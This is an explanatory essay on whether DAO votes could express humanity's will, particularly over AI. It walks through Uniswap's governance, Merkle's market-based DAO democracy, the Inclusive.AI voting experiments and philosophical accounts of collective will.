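# Can DAO voting represent the will of humanity, and who decides how the votes are counted?

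## What is a DAO, and what does its vote decide?

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members govern shared funds or software through votes that a blockchain helps to record or carry out. Most existing DAOs run financial software and the associated treasuries. Some people have proposed one open to all of humanity, to give people a say over advanced AI. Whether its votes could express what humanity wants depends partly on who votes and partly on the rules and software that run the vote, which most voters never look at.

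A blockchain is a public ledger shared by many computers, so that no operator can alter it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written whenever somebody calls it, and it can hold and pay out money. A DAO typically gives votes to the holders of a governance token, a tradable digital asset that usually carries one vote per token. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies because members, like shareholders, vote in proportion to what they own. But shareholders leave most decisions to the managers they hire. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that token holders vote on the decisions themselves. Token holders can also vote to amend the contract that governs the voting.

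DAOs mostly govern software protocols and the money around them, such as the interest rates of a lending service or the spending of a shared treasury. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) also describes DAOs that fund research, collect art or invest in start-ups. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of DAOs at over 4,000 as of 2022, though that figure is now old. Pahari and colleagues report more than $100 billion in decentralized finance, the sector where most large DAOs operate, but much of that is users' deposits rather than the DAOs' own money. DAO treasuries are smaller, and their value swings with token prices. Headlines at CryptoRank, a market-data site, put them at $17.9 billion at one time and over $34 billion at another, so these figures indicate only the order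 of magnitude.

### One proposal, from draft to execution

Uniswap is a software exchange where people swap crypto tokens without a broker. Its governance token, UNI, had an original supply of one billion. In late 2025, Adams, Ng and Walsh, writing for the company Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation, put a package called UNIfication to UNI holders. It would redirect part of the exchange's trading fees to "burning" (permanently destroying) UNI. It would also burn 100 million UNI at once and reorganize the relationship between the DAO and Uniswap Labs.

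A Uniswap proposal starts as a forum post. Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, the proposal's author allows at least seven days for discussion and then runs a five-day poll on Snapshot, a website where token holders vote without paying transaction fees. The poll needs 10 million UNI in favour. The contract does not enforce these steps. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) note in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that a holder with enough votes can skip the poll and submit a proposal directly, and that it can pass and take effect regardless of any poll result.

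An address needs 1 million UNI of voting weight to submit a proposal. The proposal is code that runs if the vote passes. According to the *Community Governance Process* on Uniswap's forum, it can move tokens out of the treasury or replace the governance contract itself.

UNI tokens carry no votes until their holder delegates them, either to their own address or to someone else, called a delegate, who can then vote with their weight. According to Uniswap, the tokens stay in the holder's wallet, and the holder can change the delegation at any time. In most DAOs, a wallet can delegate to only one other wallet, and a delegate cannot pass those votes on to anyone else.

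Two days after a proposal is submitted, the contract takes a snapshot of holdings to fix each address's voting weight, so buying UNI during the vote doesn't increase a voter's weight. Voting then opens and, according to the guidelines, lasts seven days.

The proposal passes if votes in favour outnumber votes against and total at least 40 million UNI. The simple majority is the threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. The 40 million is the quorum. A quorum is normally the minimum participation for a vote to be valid, but Uniswap counts only votes in favour towards it, and nearly all of the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined do something similar. A proposal that passes waits two days in a timelock, a contract that delays execution so that users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first. Anyone can then execute the proposal.

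UNIfication passed easily. Brave New Coin dates the voting from 20 to 25 December 2025, which is shorter than the documented week, and says that the proposal reached its quorum within two days. According to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025), the final tally was more than 125 million tokens in favour and 742 against. Nobody could work out from this tally how many people it represents, because one person can hold many addresses and one delegate can vote for thousands of holders.

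### What the code carries out, and what people must

Parts of UNIfication were written in code and would take effect once somebody triggered execution, with no manager to approve or delay them. These parts were the burn, the change in fees, and permission for a payment contract to draw 40 million UNI for Uniswap Labs in quarterly instalments over two years.

Other parts of the *UNIfication Proposal* were promises that no smart contract can carry out. Uniswap Labs would set its own fees on its website and wallet to zero, and most of the Foundation's employees would move to Labs. The code could, however, record the DAO's signature on a services agreement with Labs. A reviewer who tested the code confirmed in the proposal's forum thread that the DAO would sign automatically when the proposal was executed, and observed that Labs had not yet signed. The Block (2025) reported that the agreement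 gets its legal force from Wyoming's law on decentralized nonprofit associations. If Labs broke its promises, the token holders' remedy would presumably be a lawsuit.

In many DAOs, no code enforces the result of a vote. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 24 vote on-chain, as Uniswap does in its final round, and 24 vote off-chain, all of them on Snapshot. Off-chain voting is free, which draws in more voters, but the result is formally only advice. A trusted group has to carry it out, usually through a multi-signature wallet, which moves funds only when several keyholders approve. If the keyholders do nothing, the proposal does not take effect, however many votes it won. Two of the 24 reduce this dependence on keyholders with a system in which anybody can put down a deposit and assert that a vote passed. If someone challenges the assertion, token holders of an outside protocol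 judge the dispute.

On-chain votes are not always final either. In 11 of the on-chain DAOs, a designated authority can veto a proposal before execution. At Venus, a lending protocol outside the sample, a majority of votes favoured a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the vetoer cancelled it, which protected the treasury by overriding the majority.

Weiss quotes the investor Jake Brukhman, who concluded from half a decade of experiments that governance happened "almost everywhere else but the [block]chain". His conclusion seems too strong for a vote to change fees inside a protocol, where the code does determine the outcome. It fits much better when the vote concerns something outside the blockchain, such as how a company should behave or how a laboratory should train an AI system, because somebody with power over the company or laboratory has to choose to comply.

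### The rule, the franchise and the agenda

An aggregation rule is everything that turns individual ballots into one result. It has at least six parts, including the threshold, and DAOs differ on all of them. Most of the examples below come from the two studies by Pahari and colleagues.

| Part of the rule | What it settles | How some DAOs set it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How much each ballot counts | Uniswap: one vote per delegated token. Curve: extra weight for tokens that the holder locks up for longer |
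| Ballot form | What a voter can mark | Usually for or against; some off-chain votes offer several options |
| Counting method | How ballots produce a winner | Usually a majority; in Maker, the option with the most votes, even without a majority |
| Abstentions | What silence means | Uniswap: silence does nothing for a proposal. Lido's fast-track votes: silence is consent |
| Quorum | The minimum for a valid vote | Uniswap: 40 million UNI, all in favour |
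| Threshold | The margin needed to pass | Usually more than half of the votes; in Aave, a lead of 80,000 votes |

These details can decide the outcome even when no voter changes their mind. Suppose holders cast 500,000 votes for a proposal and 450,000 against. Under a simple majority with a quorum of 400,000, it passes. Under Aave's margin, it fails because a lead of 50,000 is too small. If the simple majority stays but the quorum rises to 600,000, the proposal passes if the quorum counts every vote and fails if it counts only votes in favour. And if three rich holders cast the 500,000 votes while two thousand small holders cast the 450,000, a count of one vote per person defeats the proposal by 2,000 to 3.

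The settings are also fairly easy to change. OpenZeppelin, which publishes a library of ready-made voting contracts, offers a module with separate numbers for the delay before voting, the length of the voting window and the voting weight needed to submit a proposal. A successful proposal can update these numbers without replacing the contract.

The franchise, the set of people entitled to vote, is a separate choice from the aggregation rule. In most DAOs anyone who acquires the token can join, but holders often have to take further steps before they can vote. Pahari and colleagues found that 12 of the 48 DAOs in their sample let any token holder vote without further steps. Another 34 require holders to register a wallet but not to say who they are, which makes it difficult to tell whether several wallets belong to one person. Only two, Goldfinch and Nexus Mutual, check identities. In 15 of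 the 48, holders must also stake tokens to register, which means locking them up for a period during which they can't sell them. A few DAOs outside this sample work on a different principle. One of them, Proof of Humanity, which Sharma and colleagues include in their study, gives each person one vote.

Someone must also decide which options reach the ballot, and usually a much narrower group controls this. In 13 of the 48 DAOs, only trusted insiders can put a proposal to a vote, and in 19 only holders above some minimum weight can. Maker lets anybody submit a proposal, but its voting site shows only those its own facilitators put forward. Uniswap once required 2.5 million UNI to submit one. According to an estimate in an old proposal to lower that threshold, which Goverland reproduces, about 33 delegates could meet it at the time, many of whom took little part in the DAO's affairs. The requirement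 is now 1 million.

Whoever drafts a proposal decides which measures are voted on together. UNIfication combined the fee change, the burn, the agreement with Labs and a budget of 20 million UNI a year in a single vote. A holder who wanted the fee change but thought the budget too generous could vote for both or against both. A near-unanimous vote on the package is therefore weak evidence that voters were nearly unanimous on each part.

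### Four conditions

The UNIfication vote supports a modest claim, that the UNI holders and delegates who voted approved the package under Uniswap's rules. The claim that a DAO vote represents the will of humanity is very much larger. It needs four conditions to hold, which later sections test in turn:

1. **The voters stand for humanity.** Either everybody votes, or the people who do vote resemble the rest closely enough that the absence of the others makes no difference. This is where the franchise matters, and turnout with it.
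2. **Their ballots express what they want.** Voters need to understand the question and answer it freely, and the agenda has to include something close to what they would choose for themselves.
3. **The rule combines the ballots in a defensible way.** If another reasonable rule would have reversed the result, someone has to explain why this one deserved to settle the matter.
4. **Whoever chose the rule had the authority to choose it.** Another vote cannot simply confer that authority, because it would need a rule of its own.

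Meeting one condition does little to meet the others. Even with a perfect register of eight billion people, a loaded question would still bias the result. If all of them were asked a fair question, it would still be unclear who had decided that, say, 51% was enough.

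## How would a DAO give humanity a say over AI?

The proposals differ mainly in what they ask people to vote on. In one, citizens only report how their year went, and a betting market determines the policy. In others, people vote on the text of an AI's instructions or on a change to a model. One research group has tried voting on model changes with real participants, but no developer had to follow the results.

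### Merkle's DAO democracy

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle designed his DAO system for national government. *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (Merkle, 2016) mentions AI mostly as one of the developments that make good government urgent. But it explains in detail how a DAO could govern a whole population, and it considers extending the system to every human being. Merkle told CoinDesk that he wondered whether DAOs could support a government people would trust, since many existing institutions lack that trust.

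He argues that people have little reason to study the questions they decide in ordinary votes. One vote almost never changes the result, campaigns spend heavily on misleading people, and winners may not do what they promised. In his system, citizens therefore don't vote on policy. Instead, once a year, each citizen rates the past year from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Software adds up the ratings and divides by the number of citizens to get the Annual Collective Welfare (ACW).

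Policies can take years to work, so Merkle folds this year's average and all later ones into a second number, the Democratic Collective Welfare, or DCW:

DCW (this year) = 0.05 × ACW (this year) + 0.95 × DCW (next year)

Written out, this year's average gets a weight of 5%, next year's 4.75%, the year after's about 4.5%, and so on.

Nobody can calculate the DCW when a decision is due, because it depends on ratings people have not yet given. Merkle therefore has traders forecast it in a prediction market, where they trade an asset whose payout depends on a future result and its price serves as the forecast. He adapts this from futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's scheme in which voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies.

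A bank sells a pair of bonds for $1. One pays the DCW in dollars and the other pays $1 minus the DCW, so the pair always pays $1 and the bank takes no risk. Suppose a trader who believes the DCW is 0.72 buys a pair and sells the first bond for $0.83. The second bond is worth $0.28 by the same estimate, so the trader expects $1.11 for the $1 spent. Sales like this push the first bond's price down towards $0.72. Each annual poll reveals part of the DCW, and the bank then exchanges old bonds for cash covering that part and new bonds on the rest.

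Anyone can propose a bill. Two markets then open, one forecasting the DCW if the bill passes and the other forecasting it if the bill fails. If the first forecast stays above the second for a week, the bill passes. The market for the outcome that didn't happen closes, and its traders get their money back. The other market continues and eventually pays out based on what citizens report.

Suppose there are five citizens, and traders expect these ratings every year:

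| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| With the bill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 |

Since the ratings are the same each year, the DCW equals the average, and the bill passes by 0.60 to 0.50. Yet the bill leaves three of the five citizens worse off. They would defeat it in an ordinary vote, and a DAO that maximized the median rating would also reject it.

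Merkle writes that there is "little room to vary" the calculation if society needs a single number, every citizen counts equally and each citizen judges their own welfare. But the median and the lowest rating also meet all three requirements. With the average, large gains for some people can outweigh small losses for more people. Using the average also assumes that a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth the same to everyone, which nobody can check.

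The 5% discount rate is also a choice. Suppose a bill would lower the average from 0.50 to 0.40 for five years and then raise it to 0.60 permanently. Its DCW is about 0.55 at Merkle's rate, so it passes, but at a rate of 20% its DCW is about 0.47 and it fails. Merkle calls any such discounting a concession to our limited ability to think ahead, and he is open to lowering the rate.

The design requires little of voters, and it can even count people who could not vote on policy at all. Merkle's example is a starving five-year-old. Whatever method the DAO uses to estimate the child's rating for the year, it clearly should not be a 1.

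The DAO treats people outside it much worse. It starts with the citizens of some territory or a set of volunteers, and admits newcomers only if the market predicts that this will benefit existing members. Merkle acknowledges that his measure gives no value to non-citizens, so the DAO would pursue a war that killed only outsiders if its own citizens gained from it. He takes this as an argument for including all of humanity, but under his rules, whether that happened would depend on the existing members' welfare.

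He also sees that the market can't price the kind of risk that worries many people about advanced AI. Nobody will buy a bond that pays only if the world has ended, so a policy with a 20% chance of ending the world can look excellent to traders. He proposes that a committee of experts vote anonymously on the danger shortly before the project goes ahead, and that a market forecast their verdict while the project is still seeking funds. That may be sensible, but it gives the gravest decisions to a small group that somebody has to choose.

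A DAO also has an incentive to raise the ratings without improving anybody's life. Merkle's nightmare is a DAO that stimulates the pleasure centres of its citizens' brains so that they always report a 1. He suggests that some polling rules may need to be unchangeable, but otherwise lets the market amend nearly everything. In *Merkle's Futarchy*, Hanson objected that a betting process that can change all the rules and replace all the judges might adopt changes that entrench themselves. In his own version, the market can't change the basic voting rules, and an independent judiciary enforces them.

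### Voting on an AI's constitution

People could instead vote on the principles a model should follow. The AGI Alignment DAO was a hackathon project named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It combined World ID, private quadratic voting and an AI constitution, which is a written statement of the values and rules that should guide a model's behaviour.

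World ID is a form of proof of personhood, a technical check that an account belongs to one unique human. In quadratic voting, casting n votes uses n squared credits, so voters can put extra weight on the articles they care about most, but each additional vote uses more credits than the last. Keeping ballots private makes votes harder to sell because a buyer cannot confirm how the seller voted.

In theory, this deals with two weaknesses of the Uniswap vote, where one person could hold many addresses and wealth bought influence. But voters have to do far more than Merkle asks of them. They have to judge how a sentence in a constitution will affect a model's behaviour, which is difficult even for the people who train models. Somebody also has to draft the sentences. None of the three parts trains an AI. The project came from a hackathon, a short competition for building prototypes, so it is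 best read as a sketch of how the voting could work.

### DAOs as a proving ground

*The DAO Proving Ground* makes a less direct case. It argues that corporations have failed to serve the public, which gives people little reason to trust one to build AGI. It proposes learning to build aligned organizations first, and argues that DAOs are a good place to practise because their rules are code, their treasuries are open to inspection and every failed vote produces data.

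In this essay, an organization is aligned to the degree that its actions stay close to the combined beliefs of its members. To measure alignment, the essay represents the organization's policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the members can decide, such as the budget for a line of research or the strictness of its publication rules. Each member has an ideal point in this space. Proposals are random moves through the space, and members vote for any move that brings the policy closer to their ideal, with one vote per token. A member's loss is the distance between the policy and their ideal point.

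Suppose the policy varies along only one dimension and stands at S, and a proposal would raise it by a small amount p. A member gains if their ideal is above S + p/2, halfway between the old policy and the new one. Members whose ideals are above the current policy therefore vote to raise it, and those whose ideals are below vote to lower it. The policy stops moving when neither group holds more than half of the tokens, which happens at the token-weighted median.

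The essay illustrates this with a carbon tax. One hundred members want $40 a ton and 99 want $45, and each holds one token. One rich member with 101 tokens wants $1,000. Weighted by tokens, the average is about $365 and the median is $45. The essay concludes that the median largely ignores the rich member despite their "majority token holding", but 101 of 300 tokens is only about a third. If that member held 200 of 399 tokens, a real majority, the median would be $1,000.

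The result doesn't carry over to several dimensions either. The author expects the policy to settle at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total weighted distance to the members' ideals. But if three members have equal tokens and their ideals form a triangle, any policy lies off at least one of the lines through two ideals. Moving the policy a small step straight towards that line brings it closer to both of those members' ideals. Two members are a majority, so another proposal can always pass, and the final policy depends on which proposals come up and when the voting stops.

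The author holds that only the public can define the public good, but then measures alignment by what an organization's members want. A DAO could score perfectly on that measure and still harm everyone else. In a forum discussion of *My take on AI Alignment*, where the author summarizes the argument, a commenter pointed out that the British and Dutch East India Companies served investors and rulers at home at the expense of people in the colonies. The author conceded that the argument would need some reframing.

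Even a DAO that served everyone would settle only part of the problem. A DAO turns its members' wishes into a decision, which code carries out. Training an AI to act on that decision in situations no voter thought about is a separate task, which the essay's model does not cover. If people could not agree on a fair way to run a DAO, that would be a bad sign for governing AI, but reaching agreement would be much weaker evidence that they could govern AI well. The author proposes simulation tools and test DAOs as next steps, so for now the case rests on the reasoning above.

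### The Inclusive.AI experiment

In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 US residents who already used generative AI tools to vote on how a model should change. OpenAI supported the research with a grant for democratic input to AI.

The researchers built a platform called Inclusive.AI and showed participants how OpenAI's GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the interpretation with a chatbot and then with one another. They had 48 hours to vote by dividing tokens among four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a user feedback loop, or analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment. The votes ran through Snapshot, the website Uniswap uses for its early polls.

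The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Two groups used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which a person's votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they spend on it, so four tokens give two votes. For each method, one group had equal tokens and the other gave 80% of the tokens to 20% of the people, to imitate the influence of early adopters. In a group of 30, that 20% is six people. If each person spent all their tokens on a single option, those six would cast 80% of the votes under weighted voting and half under quadratic voting.

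The table shows the average share of tokens that people gave each option, and their average rating of the voting process on a five-point scale. Not all of the published shares add up to 100%.

| Group | People | Keep model | More facts | Feedback loop | Emotions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 4.17 |
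| Weighted, equal | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 3.93 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes. I expect that's true in general, but it is hard to see here.

 

All four groups ranked the options in the same order, with more facts first and the current model last. Support for the winner ranged from 32.7% to 43.0%, a gap of about 10 points, but with groups this small the margin of error on that gap is roughly 15 points either way.

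The researchers also report that early adopters influenced the outcome in the 20/80 groups by narrowing the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions. The gap is narrower in those groups, but these averages count every participant equally, however many tokens they held, so they don't measure the effect of the extra tokens. Weighting the votes by tokens might have produced a different winner.

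On satisfaction, the raw means do not favour quadratic voting with equal tokens, which has the lowest rating of the four. The highest went to quadratic voting with unequal tokens, though all four are close together. The case for the equal quadratic version comes from regressions on narrower questions. One concerned whether people trusted the distribution of voting power not to produce unexpected outcomes:

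- Quadratic voting raised the rating by 0.48 points (P = 0.013) and equal tokens raised it by 0.40 (P = 0.038). The P-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.
- In a second regression, the interaction between the two came to 1.15 points (P = 0.002), which suggests that they do more together than their separate effects would add up to.

Equal tokens also raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points (P < 0.001). The survey had nine questions about the voting and ten measures of democratic quality, so if there were no real effects, about one of the 19 tests would still have a P value below 0.05 by chance. The two separate effects on unexpected outcomes are therefore rather weak evidence. The interaction and the effect on political equality are harder to dismiss, but they concern how the process felt to participants.

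Some of the paper's claims rely on comparisons the experiment didn't make. The researchers write that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but no group used one person, one vote. They also suggest that a DAO process can leave people more satisfied than centralized decisions by AI companies, but no group had decisions made for it that way.

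An earlier trial had a similar design and a broader set of participants. For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, including some with visual impairments. Half were from the United States and half from the Global South. The vote concerned stereotypes in AI-generated images, such as a picture of a nurse helping a CEO. The abstract reports that different voting rules led to different winners. However, among the 102 first-round participants, the option of tracking and applying user preferences received the largest average allocation in all four groups, at 30% to 34%. The voting method made more difference to a lower-ranked option, using additional information about the user, which received 15% to 16% under quadratic voting and 25% to 28% under the alternative. Token-weighted totals or the second round may still have produced different winners.

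In the debate experiment, the researchers chose the four options beforehand, drawing on 20 pilot studies. Participants could not, for example, vote to stop the model from interpreting political debates, and some independents wanted more options. *DAWO voting* (2026), a talk on democratic DAOs, lists control of the agenda among the political theorist Robert Dahl's requirements for democracy. The participants did not have that control, because they could only vote on the researchers' shortlist.

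### From the vote to the model

OpenAI and other developers had no obligation to adopt the winning option, and some participants doubted that any would. Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines and later audits. They also imagine adding Inclusive.AI to ChatGPT, where users could press a button to challenge a response, discuss it, and vote on improvements. The results could inform the model's later development.

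A smart contract can change Uniswap's fees, but it can't make an AI model "provide more specific facts." Somebody has to turn that request into training data or written guidance, train the model, test whether its answers improved without getting worse in other ways, and release it. The next version could undo the change. The blockchain would preserve a record of the vote, but people would have to check whether any of this happened. A DAO could withhold a developer's payment until the model met the request, but whoever judged that could, in practice, overturn the vote.

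Merkle avoids some of this by keeping an executive branch to carry out what the market approves. For AI, that requires a government with power over the developer. A DAO for all of humanity would need that power in every country where a leading developer works. None of the AGI Alignment DAO's three components provides it, and the proving-ground model assumes that the organization carries out what its members decide.

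Leading AI companies already write constitutions for their models, which Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, describes as very effective in shaping behaviour. He suggests that a "People's AI Constitution Council" might meet the democratic demands of the technology, but leaves the details for others to work out. A DAO could already vote on such a text, but the developer would still choose whether to train on it, unless a contract or a law removed that choice.

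## What could "the will of humanity" mean?

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what collective will is. Some define it as the sum of people's current preferences. Others define it as a common good that a whole population could misjudge, and some deny that it exists until people have decided something. Each definition requires a different ballot question, and the same people can give opposite answers to those questions.

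Suppose everyone votes on whether AI systems may refuse lawful requests that would seriously hurt someone, such as writing a cruel message to a bereaved family. In this made-up example, 100 people in four groups represent humanity. The last column shows their answers after a hearing about how often AI systems refuse harmless requests by mistake.

| Group | People | Would I prefer this? | Is it best for everyone? | Best for everyone, after the hearing? |
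|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 | No | No | No |
| C | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **In favour** | | **40** | **70** | **45** |

By simple majority, the proposal fails on the first question, passes on the second and fails again after the hearing.

### What people prefer now

On the simplest view, the will of humanity is the sum of what people want today. This view accepts those wants as they are, so no official or programmer gets to dismiss somebody's wish as mistaken. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) starts from everything people deliberately want for the future, and calls it "ethically dubious" to leave part of that out from the beginning.

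A ballot can measure preferences fairly directly, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how strong they are. If 40 supporters would each gain three units of welfare and 60 opponents would each lose one, the proposal loses the vote even though the total gain is 120 units and the total loss is 60. Merkle's yearly ratings and quadratic voting are both meant to measure strength, and both need a way to compare it between people.

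Even an accurate count of preferences may be a poor guide. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they are entitled to. Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't help much, because many goals can explain the same behaviour. It also reveals little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies, where a refusal might matter most.

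### What people judge best for everyone

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the "will of all", the sum of private wishes, from the general will, which aims only at the common interest. He argued that when an assembly votes on a law, each citizen should answer whether the law agrees with the general will, and the count reveals the answer. A citizen who loses the vote should conclude that he was mistaken about the common good. On this view, votes express judgements, which can be wrong in a way that a preference for chocolate can't.

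Group A's preference differs from its judgement. Its members would rather have an assistant that never refuses, but they think refusals would protect other people. Organisers can easily ask members to vote on their judgement, but they can't stop them from voting on their preference, and with a secret ballot nobody can tell which a member did.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Counting their answers is a fine way to find out what users would enjoy, but a bad way to find out whether people think, all things considered, that companies should offer such a model.

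The usual argument for trusting the majority's judgement of the common good goes back to the mathematician Condorcet. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. The argument also holds only if voters judge independently. Rousseau worried about factions for this reason, since a bloc contributes only one opinion however many members it has. Delegation in a DAO has the same effect, because a delegate who votes on behalf of thousands of holders contributes one judgement, which the contract counts thousands of times.

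A general will also requires a common good for people to judge. Rousseau thought his ideas suited small states, where people share customs and interests. Eight billion people disagree even about what "seriously hurt" means, since only some would include blasphemy. A general will is more plausible on questions such as whether everyone should survive next year.

### What people would want on reflection

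The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, in 2004 as a goal for an AI powerful enough to take over the world. The AI would work out what humanity would choose if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his basic illustration, someone who wants a diamond picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense they want box B, and a helpful AI would give them that one.

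CEV counts everyone's volition, since Yudkowsky held that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". It also allows for moral progress. Past societies accepted grave injustices, and their votes would have reflected that. Gabriel doesn't endorse CEV, but he also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

A ballot can only partly capture what people would want after more thought. The hearing in the example cut support from 70 to 45, and the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls do something similar with real people. Organizers poll a representative sample, give its members information and time to discuss it, and then poll them again. But nobody can poll the people we would be after decades of further thought. Somebody has to predict their answers, and the method of prediction then replaces the vote.

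That is least worrying when the correction is factual. Group D changed its answer because it learned something about mistaken refusals, like the person with the boxes. Group B objects in principle to a company's software deciding which lawful things people can do, so new facts may not change its members' minds. Extrapolating their views means deciding which of their other beliefs they would revise first, and a different order could lead to a different conclusion. Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that a person with full information and flawless reasoning about means could still have any goal, including a cruel one. Ruling out cruel goals requires a theory of which goals are rational, and philosophers disagree about that too.

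A DAO could ask people whether they trust a particular extrapolation. The result would measure their present trust, which has all the limits of present opinion.

### Humanity as a group agent

A company can stand by a policy that few of its employees support. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can have its own beliefs and goals if it forms them by a procedure that keeps them consistent, and then acts on them. They don't suppose that a group has a separate mind. Its views depend on its members' views, but its view on a given question can differ from what most members think.

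The example shows why a group might need such a procedure. Suppose that after the hearing, people's answers rest on two reasons:

| | A (30) | B (30) | C (15) | D (25) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems can recognize serious harm reliably enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75 |
| If they can, they should be allowed to refuse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| They should be allowed to refuse | Yes | No | Yes | No | 45 |

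Each person's answers are consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The proposal passes if the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but fails if the group votes on the conclusion directly, in which case it has to give up one of the premises. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that settles each question separately can always avoid this conflict while meeting some modest fairness conditions. Their result is related to Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining rankings.

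To find the will of a group agent, a ballot would therefore have to collect people's reasons as well as their verdicts. A DAO could do this, and it is otherwise a decent candidate for group agency because it has a fixed decision procedure and can carry out some of its decisions. But the will it formed would be the DAO's own. Humanity has no such decision procedure, and setting one up for some people would not bind the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say of the standards people might agree on for AI that somebody had better "make sure that a 'we' exists" to endorse them.

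### No will before the decision

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) take a proceduralist view in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that polls, elections and algorithms offer "reasonable representations" of a collective will, but that no such will exists apart from these procedures. The will that appears depends on choices such as who answers, whether they discuss the question first and whether they can write their own options.

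If that's right, there is no will of humanity before the vote that the counts of 40, 70 and 45 could measure, so there is no fact about which one is correct. What matters is whether people, especially those who lose, have reason to accept the decision. They might if they had an equal vote, could argue their case, and could reopen the question later. A ballot can help give them that reason. Gabriel sees a similar value in voting. One person, one vote treats people as equals and shows that they actively endorsed a principle, which a good argument for the principle cannot show.

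But proceduralists can't defend a DAO's decision by claiming that it found out what humanity wanted all along. It is also less clear how they can criticize a rigged poll as unrepresentative if there was nothing to represent. Revel and Pénigaud reply that good representations respond to real changes in what individuals want, and that representations can be wrong. Anyone describing the example honestly must report that 60 people would rather not have refusals, but they can do so without claiming that humanity opposes refusals.

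They would use AI-generated summaries of collective opinion as a guide to where people agree, but warn against making them binding. That warning would apply to a DAO that used AI to summarize its members' views and then executed the result automatically.

### Whose values, found how and combined how

Suppose an AI developer decides to follow society's values and leave its own out of it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the developer can't avoid ethical choices this way, because society has no single aggregate view. Three decisions have to come first:

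- **Standing:** whose values count.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what those values are.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine them.

The AI can't make these decisions by consulting society, since it would already need to know whom to consult and how. (The same problem arises when people vote on who may vote.)

Much of the Baum paper concerns standing, or whose values count. A self-driving car that learned its values from its passengers might drive fast to suit them, while everyone else lives with the pollution. One study Baum cites found a 13% difference in energy use per mile between ways of programming such a car. The developer also has to decide whether to count violent criminals and children, with roughly a quarter of the population under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and they can't vote. Baum also considers animals and AI systems. Including AI systems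 would be awkward in a vote on whether they may refuse requests.

In the example, choosing among the three questions in the first table is a decision about measurement, while choosing whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion is a decision about aggregation. Each voter also aggregates. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs values against one another, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. Someone in group A has already done the moral kind by weighing convenience against other people's safety before marking a ballot.

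One reason to consult the public anyway is that a group may judge more wisely than one person. Baum replies that "wiser" needs a standard. Using the public's own view as the standard makes the argument circular, and using any other view means the developer has chosen an ethical position. The other common reason is fairness, because people deserve a say in what affects them. Baum's argument is weaker against this reason. It shows that a developer can't be neutral, but a developer who chooses whom to count and how still imposes much less than one who writes the AI's values alone. Baum accepts that fixing an AI's values in advance also raises some of the same questions, such as whether future people matter.

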